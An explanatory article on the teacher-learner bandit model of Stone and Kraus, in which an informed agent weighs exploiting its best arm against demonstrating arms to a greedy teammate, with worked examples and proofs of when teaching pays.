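# Teacher-learner bandit models: when an informed agent should teach a less capable teammate

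## What situation does the teacher-learner bandit describe?

The teacher-learner bandit is a mathematical model of two agents who work for the same total reward and take turns choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. The teacher knows what every option is worth. The learner knows only the payoffs it has seen and has access to fewer options. On each turn, the teacher can take the best option for its immediate payoff, or take one of the learner's options so that the learner sees another result from it. Stone and Kraus (2010) introduced the model in *To Teach or not to Teach?* to study when the teacher should make each choice. The model draws on the theory of multi-armed bandits, which studies repeated choice under uncertainty, and on ad hoc teamwork, which studies cooperation between agents that could not agree on a plan beforehand.

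### Two robots and three beaches

Stone and Kraus start from a story in which engineers build a robot in 2009 to collect aluminium cans from two beaches. The robot works one beach at low tide, takes the cans to a machine that counts them, and recharges through the next tide. High water and scavengers clear whatever it leaves behind, so the number of cans it finds on a trip does not depend on where it went last. The beaches get busier or quieter from month to month, but stay roughly steady within a month. The engineers therefore program the robot to try each beach once at the start of the month, then keep going to the one with the highest average haul so far.

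By 2015 the robot still works, but nobody can reprogram it, because the programming language has died out or a connector has broken. Aluminium has become expensive enough that the community wants cans from every tide, so it commissions a second robot to collect while the first one recharges. There is now a third beach, busier than the other two, which the old robot does not know about or cannot reach over the rougher ground. A municipal website now forecasts how busy each beach will be that month, but only the new robot can read it. Each robot sees where the other went and how many cans it brought back, and they do not communicate in any other way.

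If the new robot worked alone, it would go to the third beach every time. But suppose the old robot had an unlucky first trip to the better of its two beaches, so its rule now sends it to the worse one, possibly for the rest of the month. The new robot could spend a trip on the better of those two beaches and bring back a good haul, raising the average that the old robot acts on. The team would lose whatever extra the third beach would have yielded on that trip, but Stone and Kraus show that this is sometimes worthwhile.

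### Bandits, and three rules for playing them

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each pull of an arm returns a random payoff from a fixed distribution that the player usually does not know. The player wants the largest total payoff. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that the player's choices determine which payoffs it sees, so gathering information competes with earning reward. The player exploits when it pulls the arm that looks best and explores when it pulls another arm to learn more about it.

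The old robot follows the greedy rule, which always exploits. Two other rules matter later, and a small example shows how all three differ. Suppose every pull gives a reward of either 1 or 0. Arm1 gave 1 on one of its two pulls, so its average is 0.5. Arm2 gave 1 on five of its eight pulls, so its average is 0.625.

- A greedy player pulls Arm2, because 0.625 is the higher average.
- An ε-greedy player does the same most of the time, but with probability ε it picks an arm at random. The random pick can land on the leading arm too, so, as *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) sets out, the leader among k arms gets probability 1 − ε + ε/k and every other arm gets ε/k. With ε = 0.1 and two arms, that means Arm2 with probability 0.95 and Arm1 with probability 0.05.
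- A UCB player ("upper confidence bound") adds a bonus for uncertainty to each average. In the version called UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed for payoffs between 0 and 1, the bonus is √(2 ln N / n), where N counts all pulls so far and n counts the pulls of that arm. Here N is 10. Arm1 scores 0.5 + 1.52 = 2.02 and Arm2 scores 0.625 + 0.76 = 1.38, so the player pulls Arm1, the arm it knows less about.

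The greedy rule is bad by the standards of bandit theory, which measures a rule by its regret, the expected loss from not pulling the best arm every time. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains why greedy regret generally grows in proportion to the number of pulls: the best arm can give a low reward on its first pull, and the player may then never return to it. For example, suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and 0 otherwise, and a player tries each once. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better arm gives 0 and the worse arm gives 1. The greedy player then stays with the worse arm forever, because the better arm's average remains 0 and the worse arm's average can never fall to 0. A constant ε also gives regret that grows in proportion to the number of pulls, since the player never stops making random choices. Auer and colleagues proved that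 UCB1 keeps the growth logarithmic, which Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 to be the slowest growth possible.

Stone and Kraus defend the greedy robot on the practical grounds that its two beaches were about equally busy and cans were worth little, so a slightly wrong choice did little harm. Greediness matters in the later problem because a greedy player does not pull an arm it has underrated, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. A second agent can collect that evidence.

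### Teamwork without prior agreement

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, published two months after the bandit paper, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed the wider problem as a challenge to AI researchers. In their opening example, someone falls off a bicycle in a foreign park and several strangers run to help. The strangers all want the same thing, but they don't all speak the same language, and nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training. The paper defines an ad hoc team setting as one where agents with different knowledge and abilities have perfectly aligned goals but have had no earlier opportunity to coordinate.

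The challenge was to build one agent that does well in such settings, and the paper proposes a way to score it. An evaluator draws a competent team at random, replaces one member with the candidate, and records how the team does, repeating this over many tasks and teams for each candidate. The procedure rates an individual agent, which is appropriate if the designer controls only that agent.

*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and credits the formal definition to the 2010 challenge. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) found 464 papers that used the phrase. The problem remains open. *JaxAHT* (2026) compares current algorithms on cooperative games such as Overcooked and Hanabi and reports that none consistently performs best.

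The designer of the new can-collecting robot knows the old one's program completely and can predict what it will do, so it is hard to see what makes the team "ad hoc". Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2013) concede in *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate*, an expanded version of the bandit work, that this assumption may seem to remove something essential. They answer with the example of a disaster site where rescue robots arrive from many countries. Engineers may know how each type of robot behaves but not which types will turn up together, so each robot has to work out on the spot what to do in its team. The paper also gives the example of legacy agents, machines that are still useful when nobody can change them any more. The 2010 challenge paper compares these to the COBOL programs that firms had to bring programmers out of retirement to fix before the year 2000.

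The survey by Mirsky and colleagues supports the reply. It gives three defining conditions: the agents have no prior coordination, the designer has no control over the teammates, and all the agents share a common objective. None of these requires the designed agent to be ignorant of its teammates, and the survey explicitly states that it may know some teammates' policies.

So the robots qualify, but assuming that the learner follows a fixed rule known to the teacher leaves out part of the problem. The learner effectively becomes part of the teacher's environment, so the teacher faces a single-agent planning problem and doesn't have to find out what sort of partner it has. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) describes the field as having started with known teammates and then relaxed that assumption step by step. Teammates whose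 behaviour the teacher does not know come up later, in connection with messages.

### The model in full

There are three arms. The teacher can pull any of them: Arm∗, Arm1 or Arm2. The learner can pull only Arm1 or Arm2. In each round the teacher pulls first, both agents see the payoff, then the learner pulls and both see that payoff too. Stone and Kraus use this notation, where i stands for 1, 2 or ∗:

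- µi is the expected payoff of Armi, with µ∗ > µ1 > µ2.
- ni is the number of times that either agent has pulled Armi so far.
- mi is the sum of the payoffs from those pulls.
- x̄i = mi/ni is the sample average of Armi.
- r is the number of rounds left, that is, the number of turns each agent still has.

The arm labels reflect what the teacher knows; the learner does not know which of its arms is Arm1. The learner pulls whichever arm has the higher sample average. It treats an arm that nobody has pulled as having an infinite average, so it tries untested arms first and chooses at random if both are untested. The teacher is risk-neutral and aims to maximise the expected sum of all 2r remaining payoffs, weighting its own and the learner's equally. It must choose which arm to pull, given r, the payoff distributions, and the current n's and x̄'s.

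In the earlier example, Arm1 has one success in two pulls and Arm2 has five in eight. If the teacher pulls Arm∗, the learner's averages don't change and it pulls Arm2. If the teacher pulls Arm1 and it succeeds, Arm1's average rises to 2/3, above Arm2's 0.625, and the learner switches to Arm1. If it fails, the average falls to 1/3 and the learner stays with Arm2. If Arm1 instead had ten successes in twenty pulls, its average would also be 0.5, but one more success would raise it only to 11/21, about 0.52, and the learner would still pull Arm2. The teacher therefore has to track the number of pulls as well as the averages.

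Each assumption rules something out, and the beach story supplies a reason for each.

| Assumption | In the beach story | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher knows all payoff distributions | The new robot reads the forecast | The teacher has no need to explore, so its only choice is between exploiting and teaching |
| The learner can pull only Arm1 and Arm2 | The old robot cannot get to the third beach | Each demonstration costs the teacher µ∗ − µ1 in expected payoff |
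| Both agents see every payoff | Each robot sees the other's destination and haul | A pull by the teacher counts as evidence for the learner |
| The number of rounds left is finite, and the teacher knows it | Conditions reset every month | A lesson has a definite time in which to pay off |
| The learner follows a known greedy rule | Nobody can change the 2009 program | The teacher can predict the response to any payoff, and the learner can get stuck |
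| The agents exchange no messages | The old robot's designers did not foresee a partner | The teacher can inform the learner only by pulling an arm |

The story does not fit the model perfectly, because the website forecasts average popularity, while the teacher in the model knows the whole distribution of payoffs. This matters because the chance that one haul is large enough to change the learner's choice depends on how much hauls vary. Stone and Kraus also mention a variant in which the teacher knows the set of distributions but not which one belongs to which arm, so the teacher would have to explore as well.

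The visibility of payoffs is also a bit awkward, because a robot whose builders never imagined a second robot still includes the second robot's hauls in its own averages. The 2013 article by Stone and colleagues gives a more believable example, an old Mars rover whose designers expected other robots and gave it the ability to observe them and act on what it saw. In both stories, the learner treats the teacher's payoffs as plain data. It infers nothing from a better-informed partner's choice of a second-rate beach, although a human colleague might well do so.

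The ban on messages was normal for the field at the time. *Communicating with Unknown Teammates* (Barrett, Agmon and colleagues, 2014) notes that ad hoc teamwork research had focused on agents that do not communicate directly. The shared payoff is still normal, since the vast majority of existing work gives all teammates one common reward function, according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026). Sharing the payoff avoids a problem that economists find when several self-interested players face the same bandit and can watch each other's results, because each player would then like the others to try the risky arms first.

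The 2010 challenge paper recasts the model as robot soccer. A centre midfielder can pass to any of three forwards, while a newly arrived outside midfielder can pass to only two of them and is still learning how good they are.

The papers use different names for the agents. The teacher is Robot B in the 2010 bandit paper and Agent A in the 2013 article. Mirsky and colleagues use "learner" for the agent the designer controls, even though that agent is the teacher in this model.

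### Two changes that remove the dilemma

Suppose first that Arm∗ is not the best arm. The best arm is then Arm1, which the learner can also pull. The teacher can show the learner the best arm without giving up any expected payoff, so Stone and Kraus conclude that, trivially, the teacher should always pull the arm with the largest expected payoff.

"Trivially" is slightly too strong. Suppose the arms return 1 or 0, with µ1 = 0.5, µ∗ = 0.49 and µ2 = 0.3, and one round is left. Arm1 has returned 1 on its only pull and Arm2 on three of its five, so the learner is about to pull Arm1. If the teacher pulls Arm∗, the team's expected reward is 0.49 + 0.5 = 0.99. If the teacher pulls Arm1, half the time it returns 0, its average drops from 1 to 0.5, and the learner switches to Arm2. Pulling Arm1 therefore gives an expected reward of only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.90. The teacher does better to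 pull Arm∗, even though Arm1 is the best arm. It gives up a little reward to avoid an unlucky demonstration, but it never faces the original dilemma of having to give up reward to provide one.

The other change is to stop counting the teacher's rewards toward the team's total. Stone and Kraus call a teacher embedded when its own actions gain or lose reward for the team. A teacher that isn't embedded can demonstrate as often as it likes without reducing the team's reward. It may still have to consider which demonstrations work best, but it no longer has to weigh a demonstration's benefit against lost reward.

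Most earlier research on artificial teachers was of this kind. The closest precedent that Stone and Kraus found is a 1996 paper by Brafman and Tennenholtz, in which a teacher who understands a repeated game plays it with a learner who does not. The teacher's goal is mostly to maximise how often the learner picks the right action, whatever the teacher's own moves cost. Outcomes in the game are also deterministic, which, as Stone and colleagues observe in the 2013 article, makes teaching considerably easier because a good action can never look bad through bad luck. Brafman and Tennenholtz also considered costly teaching, but for that case they offered a policy and evaluated it by experiment in a simple coordination game.

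## When is a single demonstration worth its cost?

The dilemma is easiest to analyse when only one round remains. The teacher pulls an arm, then the learner pulls one, and the game ends. A demonstration can therefore affect only the learner's single pull, so simple arithmetic is enough to decide every case.

Suppose both of the learner's arms already have at least one pull. If Arm1 has the higher sample average, the learner is about to pull it anyway, and the teacher should take Arm∗, because µ∗ + µ1 is the most the team can expect from a round. The harder case is x̄1 < x̄2, where the learner is about to pull its worse arm. The teacher can let that happen and collect µ∗, or it can pull Arm1 and hope for a payoff high enough to change the learner's choice. (Pulling Arm2 is never worthwhile, as the next section explains.)

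### An example in which teaching wins

Stone and Kraus show by example that exploiting is not always best. The expected payoffs are µ∗ = 10, µ1 = 9 and µ2 = 5. Each of the learner's arms has been pulled once, and Arm1 returned 6 while Arm2 returned 7. Arm1's result was below its expected payoff and Arm2's was above, so the learner prefers Arm2 even though Arm1 is better.

If the teacher pulls Arm∗, the learner pulls Arm2, and the team expects 10 + 5 = 15. If the teacher pulls Arm1 and gets a payoff of y, Arm1's average becomes (6 + y)/2, which is above Arm2's average of 7 when y is above 8. Stone and Kraus write η for the probability of such a payoff and assume it is greater than 1/2. The team then expects 9 from the teacher's pull, and the learner's pull adds 9 with probability η or 5 with probability 1 − η. The expected total is 14 + 4η, which is more than 16.

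The assumption about η is stronger than the example needs, since 14 + 4η exceeds 15 whenever η is above 1/4. But the example still needs some lower bound on η, because an arm with an expected payoff of 9 may rarely pay more than 8. Suppose Arm1 pays 6 nine times out of ten and 36 the rest of the time. Its expected payoff is still 9, and a first payoff of 6 is likely, but η is only 0.1. Teaching then yields 14.4, which is less than 15, so the teacher should exploit.

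The result also doesn't depend on the learner being perfectly greedy. Stone and Kraus note that if the learner picks an arm at random 1% of the time, the two totals stay close to 16 and 15.

### Comparing the cost with the benefit

The same comparison works for any payoff distributions. Let q be the probability that a demonstration makes the learner switch from Arm2 to Arm1. The team's expected totals are:

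- Exploiting: µ∗ + µ2
- Teaching: µ1 + qµ1 + (1 − q)µ2

Subtracting one from the other shows that teaching is better when

q(µ1 − µ2) > µ∗ − µ1.

The left-hand side is the benefit of the demonstration, which is the chance that the learner switches multiplied by the improvement in its expected payoff if it does. The right-hand side is the cost of the demonstration.

The benefit of a demonstration is similar to what decision theorists call the expected value of sample information, which is the expected gain from seeing more data before making a choice. Here, however, the learner makes the choice and the teacher works out what the data are worth, calculating q, µ1 and µ2 from the true distributions.

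To find q, the teacher needs to know how large a payoff would cause the switch. After a payoff of y, Arm1's average is (n1x̄1 + y)/(n1 + 1). This is above x̄2 when

y > x̄2(n1 + 1) − x̄1n1.

The right-hand side equals x̄2 + n1(x̄2 − x̄1), so the payoff must beat Arm2's average by more than the gap between the two averages times the number of pulls of Arm1 so far. If Arm1's average is 1 below Arm2's, the next payoff must beat x̄2 by more than 1 after one pull of Arm1, and by more than 10 after ten pulls.

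A single demonstration works best on a learner that is only slightly wrong. The learner's mistake reduces expected reward by µ1 − µ2 no matter how badly it underrates Arm1, but a larger error in x̄1 makes the mistake harder to correct.

### Arms that pay 1 or 0

Now suppose that each arm pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Then µ is the same as p, and m counts the successes so far. A payoff of 0 can't raise Arm1's average, so the learner will switch only if the demonstration succeeds. Stone and Kraus conclude that the teacher should pull Arm1 if both of these conditions hold:

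1. (m1 + 1)/(n1 + 1) > m2/n2
2. p∗ − p1 < p1(p1 − p2)

The first inequality holds if one success would lift Arm1's average above Arm2's. In that case, q equals p1, and the second inequality compares the teacher's expected loss with the learner's expected gain, as above. The expected totals are then p∗ + p2 for exploiting and p1 + p1² + (1 − p1)p2 for teaching. If one success is not enough, q is 0 and teaching yields only p1 + p2, so the teacher should exploit.

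Stone and colleagues give an example in which teaching is only slightly worse than exploiting. The success probabilities are p∗ = 0.5, p1 = 0.4 and p2 = 0.16. Arm1 has succeeded once in three pulls and Arm2 twice in five, so their averages are 1/3 and 0.4. A success would raise Arm1's average to 2/4 = 0.5, enough to change the learner's choice. But the demonstration gives up 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 in expected payoff and gains only 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.16) = 0.096. Exploiting yields 0.66 in total and teaching 0.656, so the teacher should exploit.

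If p∗ were 0.49 instead, the cost would fall to 0.09 and the teacher should teach. A longer record for Arm1 could still rule teaching out. With four successes in twelve pulls, Arm1's average is also 1/3, but one more success would raise it only to 5/13, or about 0.38.

The cost-benefit condition is hard to meet when successes are rare. A low p1 makes a successful demonstration unlikely and limits what the learner can gain by switching. Even if Arm2 never succeeds, the benefit is only p1². When p1 is 0.1, a demonstration is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.01.

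A demonstration that can't change the learner's next choice is worthless in the last round, but with more rounds left, two demonstrations together might change a choice that one could not. Russo and Van Roy (2014) describe a similar problem for a single player in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*. In their example, the player has to find the one good item among d candidates and can test several at once. The knowledge gradient rule values a test only for what the player could do with its result immediately. It gives no value to a group test that can't identify the item by itself, so it checks the candidates one at a time. Testing half of the remaining candidates at each step would find the item in log2(d) steps, or six steps for 64 candidates.

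### Normally distributed payoffs

For payoffs that follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, let Φ(y) be the probability that a payoff from Arm1 is below y. Then q is 1 − Φ(y), with y set to the payoff that Arm1 needs in order to draw level with Arm2. Dividing the cost by µ1 − µ2 gives the rule in the form that Stone and Kraus use. The teacher should pull Arm1 if and only if

1 − Φ(x̄2(n1 + 1) − x̄1n1) > (µ∗ − µ1)/(µ1 − µ2).

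(Their text describes Φ itself as the probability of success, but the inequality they print correctly has 1 − Φ.)

They illustrate the rule with µ∗ = 10, µ1 = 9 and µ2 = 7. Payoffs from Arm1 have a standard deviation of 2. Each of the learner's arms has one pull, and the one from Arm2 paid 8. The ratio on the right is (10 − 9)/(9 − 7) = 0.5, so a demonstration has to succeed more than half the time. The outcome depends on what Arm1 paid on its first pull:

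| Arm1's first payoff | Payoff needed to draw level | Chance of exceeding it | Total from teaching | Total from exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.99 | 9.01 | 0.498 | 16.996 | 17 |
| 7.01 | 8.99 | 0.502 | 17.004 | 17 |

The decision flips at a first payoff of exactly 7, because the payoff needed is then 9, which is Arm1's expected payoff. Arm1's payoffs are normally distributed, so the chance of exceeding 9 is one half. The decision matters little this close to the boundary, since the better choice gains the team only 0.004.

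The standard deviation doesn't affect this boundary, but in other cases it determines whether the teacher should teach. Suppose µ∗ is 9.5 and Arm1's first payoff was 6. The cost is now 0.5, so a demonstration must have more than a 0.25 chance of succeeding, and it succeeds only if its payoff is above 10. The chance of that is about 0.31 with a standard deviation of 2, so the teacher should teach, but only about 0.16 with a standard deviation of 1, so the teacher should exploit. A noisier arm can therefore be better to demonstrate when only an unusually high payoff will change the learner's choice.

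Stone and Kraus point out that normally distributed payoffs combine two conditions that are separate when payoffs are binary. With payoffs of 1 and 0, the learner's past observations determine whether a success would change its choice, and the true probabilities determine whether the attempt is worth its cost. With normal payoffs, both enter the same inequality. A payoff large enough to change the learner's choice is always possible, so the teacher can't rule out a demonstration just by looking at the learner's averages.

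So a demonstration that is very unlikely to succeed can still be worth trying if it gives up little payoff. In another of the paper's examples, µ∗ = 2.025, µ1 = 2 and µ2 = 1, and Arm1's payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. The learner has seen one payoff of 3 from Arm1 and one of 3.4 from Arm2. To make the learner switch, the demonstration needs a payoff above 3.8 (the paper misprints this as .38), which has a probability of 0.036. Demonstrating Arm1 gives up only 0.025 in expected payoff and a switch would gain 1, so the expected total is 3.036 with teaching and 3.025 without. The starting point is artificial, because Arm2's payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.0001 around 1 and would essentially never reach 3.4. But the example shows that the teacher may have reason to demonstrate Arm1 even if the learner already overrates it, as long as the learner overrates Arm2 by more.

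### Choosing which arm to demonstrate

Extra arms that only the teacher can pull make no difference, since it would only ever use the best of them. If the learner has extra arms, however, the teacher has to decide which one to demonstrate. Let Arm1 to Armz be the learner's arms in decreasing order of expected payoff, and let Armi be the one with the highest sample average, which the learner is about to pull.

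If the teacher demonstrates another arm, Armj, only that arm's average changes. The learner will pull Armj if its new average is above x̄i, and Armi otherwise. Let qj be the probability that it switches. The team expects µj + qjµj + (1 − qj)µi, compared with µ∗ + µi from exploiting, so the demonstration is worthwhile if

qj(µj − µi) > µ∗ − µj.

The cost on the right is always positive, so Armj must be better than the arm the learner is about to pull. If several arms pass the test, the teacher should demonstrate the one with the highest expected total.

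The teacher should sometimes demonstrate an arm other than the learner's best one. Stone and colleagues extend the earlier example by adding an arm with an expected payoff of 9.1 whose only observed payoff was −100. The team would do slightly better if the learner switched to this arm rather than to the one worth 9. But the learner would switch to it only if a demonstration yielded more than 114, so the teacher should demonstrate the arm worth 9.

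Less extreme histories can have the same effect. Suppose µ∗ = 10 and the learner's three arms have normally distributed payoffs with means of 9, 8.8 and 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Each arm has been pulled once, yielding 6, 7.8 and 8 respectively. The learner is about to pull Arm3.

| Teacher pulls | Teacher's expected payoff | Chance that the learner switches | Learner's expected payoff | Total |
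|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm∗ | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Arm1 | 9 | 0.31 | 6.23 | 15.23 |
| Arm2 | 8.8 | 0.62 | 7.35 | 16.15 |

Either demonstration beats exploiting, but Arm2 is the better choice because the learner is twice as likely to switch to it.

The choice is simpler if rewards are 1 or 0. A demonstration of Armj can work only if (mj + 1)/(nj + 1) is above mi/ni, in which case qj equals pj. The expected total from teaching is pj + pj² + (1 − pj)pi, which increases with pj for any arm better than Armi. So the teacher only needs to find the best arm that a single success would put in the lead and check whether p∗ − pj is less than pj(pj − pi), because if that arm fails the check, all the others do too.

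In the manuscript of the article by Stone and colleagues, the rule for normal payoffs appears to contain a misprint. It compares the chance of success with (µ∗ − µj)/(µ1 − µi), but the derivation gives µj − µi in the denominator. The manuscript's formula for the expected total also implies µj − µi, and its rule for binary arms has the corresponding term, pj − pi. The two versions agree when the teacher demonstrates Arm1, so the difference doesn't affect any result for a learner with two arms.

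The error matters when the teacher is considering an arm other than Arm1. Because µ1 is larger than µj, the printed ratio is too small and the test is too easy to pass. Suppose µ∗ = 10 and the learner's arms are worth 9, 8 and 6. The learner is about to pull Arm3, Arm1's average is too low for one payoff to rescue, and a demonstration of Arm2 would succeed with probability 0.8. The printed ratio is 2/3, so the teacher would teach. But the teacher gives up 2 by demonstrating Arm2, and the learner would gain only 2 even if it were certain to switch. Teaching yields an expected total of 15.6, while exploiting yields 16. The corrected ratio is 2/2 = 1, which no probability can exceed, so the teacher would exploit.

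## Which arms should the teacher never pull?

With one round left, the teacher can compare expected totals directly. With more rounds left, every plan branches on payoffs that nobody has seen yet, and the comparison soon gets long. Stone and Kraus shorten it with two rules that hold for any number of rounds and any payoff distributions, provided that µ∗ > µ1 > µ2:

- The duplication rule: never pull the arm that the learner is about to pull.
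- The worst-arm rule: never pull Arm2.

Under these rules, once the learner has seen a payoff from both of its arms, teaching can be right only if the learner is about to pull Arm2 and the teacher demonstrates Arm1.

### The arm that the learner is about to pull

Suppose µ∗ = 10, µ1 = 9 and µ2 = 5, and the learner has seen one payoff of 8 from Arm1 and one of 7 from Arm2. It is about to pull Arm1, which is the right choice, but it has so little evidence that a payoff below 6 from Arm1 would make it switch to Arm2. If the teacher pulled Arm1 now to give the learner more evidence, it would give up expected payoff just to provide, one turn earlier, the same evidence the learner is about to collect itself.

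To prove this, suppose each arm's payoffs are drawn in advance and placed in a fixed queue that neither agent can see. Each pull of an arm, by either agent, takes the next payoff in its queue. Because the payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, drawing them in advance doesn't change any expected total, and it lets us compare two plans payoff by payoff.

Suppose at least two rounds are left. In plan S, the teacher pulls Arm1 and then follows the best plan for the remaining rounds. In plan T, the teacher pulls Arm∗ twice and then does what it would have done under S from the second round on.

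1. In S, the teacher takes the next payoff in Arm1's queue. The learner sees it and responds by pulling one of its arms. Which one may depend on the payoff.
2. In T, the teacher pulls Arm∗, which leaves the learner's averages unchanged. The learner therefore pulls Arm1, as it was going to, and takes the payoff that the teacher took in S.
3. The teacher pulls Arm∗ again. The learner has now seen exactly what it had seen in S when it responded, so it pulls the same arm and gets the same payoff.
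4. After two rounds of T, the learner's record is the same as after one round of S. The teacher can now follow S, one round behind, until the game ends.

The only pulls in T without a counterpart in S are the two pulls of Arm∗ at the start, which are worth 2µ∗. The only pulls in S without a counterpart in T are those of its last round, which are worth at most µ∗ + µ1. So T is better by at least

2µ∗ − (µ∗ + µ1) = µ∗ − µ1.

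S is the best plan that opens with Arm1, and T beats it, so opening with Arm1 is never optimal here. T may not be the best plan overall. If only one round is left, there is no room for two pulls of Arm∗, but exploiting then gives µ∗ + µ1, the most a round can yield. In the example, opening with Arm1 lowers the team's expected reward by at least 1, however many rounds remain.

The argument holds whichever arm the learner is about to pull, so the teacher shouldn't pull Arm2 if the learner is about to pull it.

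The proof doesn't require a greedy learner either. It works for any learner whose next pull the teacher can predict from the payoffs seen so far, and Stone and colleagues remark that little of their analysis relies on the learner's particular policy. The proof doesn't cover an ε-greedy learner, because it might make a random pull in the first round of T instead of the expected one, and the two records would no longer match.

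### Untested arms

The learner always tries untested arms first, so what the teacher should do depends on which arms are untested.

If both of the learner's arms are untested, the learner picks between them at random, so the teacher can't predict the next pull, but the same comparison still works. If the teacher demonstrates one arm, the learner tests the other in the same round. If the teacher pulls Arm∗ twice instead, the learner tests both arms, and its record ends up the same. The team again gains two pulls of Arm∗ and gives up one final round. In the beach story, the new robot should therefore start each month at the third beach and leave the old robot to try its two beaches alone.

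If only Arm1 is untested, the learner is about to pull it. The duplication rule excludes Arm1 and the worst-arm rule excludes Arm2, so the teacher should again exploit.

Stone and Kraus state the result more broadly, saying that the teacher should not teach when n1 = 0 "and/or" n2 = 0. This includes the case where the learner has tried Arm1 but not Arm2. Their proof doesn't cover that case, because the learner is about to pull Arm2 and the duplication rule doesn't prohibit demonstrating Arm1.

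Demonstrating Arm1 can be the right choice. Suppose µ∗ = 0.91, Arm1 pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and Arm2 always pays 0.6. Arm1 paid 0 on its only pull, Arm2 is untested, and two rounds are left. The learner will test Arm2 in the first round whatever the teacher does, and will then rate it at 0.6. One success would raise Arm1's average only to 1/2, but two would raise it to 2/3. The teacher therefore has to start demonstrating Arm1 in the first round to change the learner's last pull.

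- If the teacher exploits in the first round, it can't change the learner's last pull, so it should exploit again. The total is 2 × 0.91 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.02.
- If the teacher demonstrates Arm1, the first round is worth 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. With probability 0.9 the demonstration succeeds, and a second one makes the last round worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.77. Otherwise the teacher should exploit, which makes it worth 1.51. The total is 1.5 + 0.9 × 1.77 + 0.1 × 1.51 = 3.244.

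So the rule holds whenever Arm1 has no payoff yet, but not when only Arm2 lacks one. In their 2013 summary, Stone and colleagues kept the "and/or" for two learner arms. For more than two, they restricted the rule to a learner that has not tried any arm.

### Why Arm2 is harder to rule out

Stone and Kraus prove that the teacher should never pull Arm2, the worst arm. The duplication rule already forbids it when the learner is about to pull Arm2. The remaining case is when the learner is about to pull Arm1. Stone and Kraus call the proof that includes this case "surprisingly subtle", although the case looks even easier because the learner is already making the right choice.

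Pulling Arm2 can still do some good. Take µ∗ = 10, µ1 = 9 and µ2 = 5 again, but suppose that the learner has seen one payoff of 8 from Arm1 and one of 7.5 from Arm2. It overrates Arm2, and it will switch to Arm2 if Arm1 yields less than 7 next time. If the teacher pulls Arm2 first and gets a typical payoff of 5, Arm2's average drops to 6.25. Arm1 would then have to yield less than 4.5 for the learner to switch, so the teacher's pull makes that mistake less likely.

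If the teacher pulls Arm2 to protect the learner from pulling it by mistake, the teacher gives up µ∗ − µ2 = 5 in expected payoff for certain. The mistake itself would lose only µ1 − µ2 = 4, because the learner would be pulling Arm2 in place of Arm1, and it may never happen. Arm2's payoff is also just as informative when the learner pulls it.

That is only the intuition, and the proof for the duplication rule doesn't apply here. If the teacher pulls Arm∗ twice, the learner may pull Arm1 twice, and its record will then lack the payoff from Arm2 that it would have seen in the other plan. The records from the two plans may match after a few rounds or after many, or they may never match.

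### Reconstructing the other plan

Stone and colleagues solve this by having the teacher simulate the plan it did not choose. Let S now be any plan that starts with Arm2. In plan T, the teacher pulls Arm∗ and uses the payoffs the learner uncovers to work out what would have happened in S.

Because the queues are fixed, the first payoff the learner gets from Arm2 in T is the one the teacher would have got from its opening pull in S. Once the learner has uncovered it, the teacher can reconstruct the first step of S, and it can continue as long as it has seen the payoffs the next steps require. If the learner's record in the reconstruction ever matches its real record, the teacher stops simulating and follows S from that point.

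For example, suppose the learner has seen one payoff of 6 from Arm1 and one of 5 from Arm2, and four rounds are left. The next payoffs in Arm1's queue are 5, 1 and 7, and the next in Arm2's queue is 2. The payoffs from the learner's arms are in brackets.

| Round | Teacher in S | Learner in S | Teacher in T | Learner in T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arm2 (2) | Arm1 (5) | Arm∗ | Arm1 (5) |
| 2 | Arm∗ | Arm1 (1) | Arm∗ | Arm1 (1) |
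| 3 | Arm∗ | Arm1 (7) | Arm∗ | Arm2 (2) |
| 4 | Arm∗ | Arm1 | Arm∗ | Arm1 (7) |

In S, the opening pull lowers Arm2's average to 3.5. Arm1's average never falls below 4, so the learner keeps pulling Arm1. By the duplication rule, the teacher should then pull Arm∗ from that point on.

In T, the teacher can't reconstruct any of S during the first two rounds, because S begins with a payoff from Arm2 that nobody has seen. By then Arm1's average has dropped to 4, below Arm2's 5, so the learner pulls Arm2 in round 3 and gets 2. Now the teacher can reconstruct the first two rounds of S. In both plans, the learner has seen 6, 5 and 1 from Arm1, and 5 and 2 from Arm2. In round 4, the teacher copies round 3 of S.

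S contains three pulls of Arm∗, four of Arm1 and one of Arm2. T contains the same pulls, except that one pull of Arm1 is replaced by a pull of Arm∗.

The general proof counts pulls in the same way. Each agent chooses an arm before seeing the payoff, so a plan's expected total depends only on how many times it can expect to pull each arm. If T contains a more pulls of Arm∗ than S and b fewer pulls of Arm2, its advantage is

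a(µ∗ − µ1) + b(µ1 − µ2).

It is therefore enough to show that a is always at least 1 and that b is never negative.

**The records match at some point.** Suppose the learner's record after k rounds of T matches its record after j rounds of S. In T, only the learner has pulled its arms, so it has seen k new payoffs. In S, it has seen at least j + 1, because the teacher's opening pull adds one to the j from the learner's own pulls. Matching records have the same number of payoffs, so k is larger than j, and T reaches the matching record later than S.

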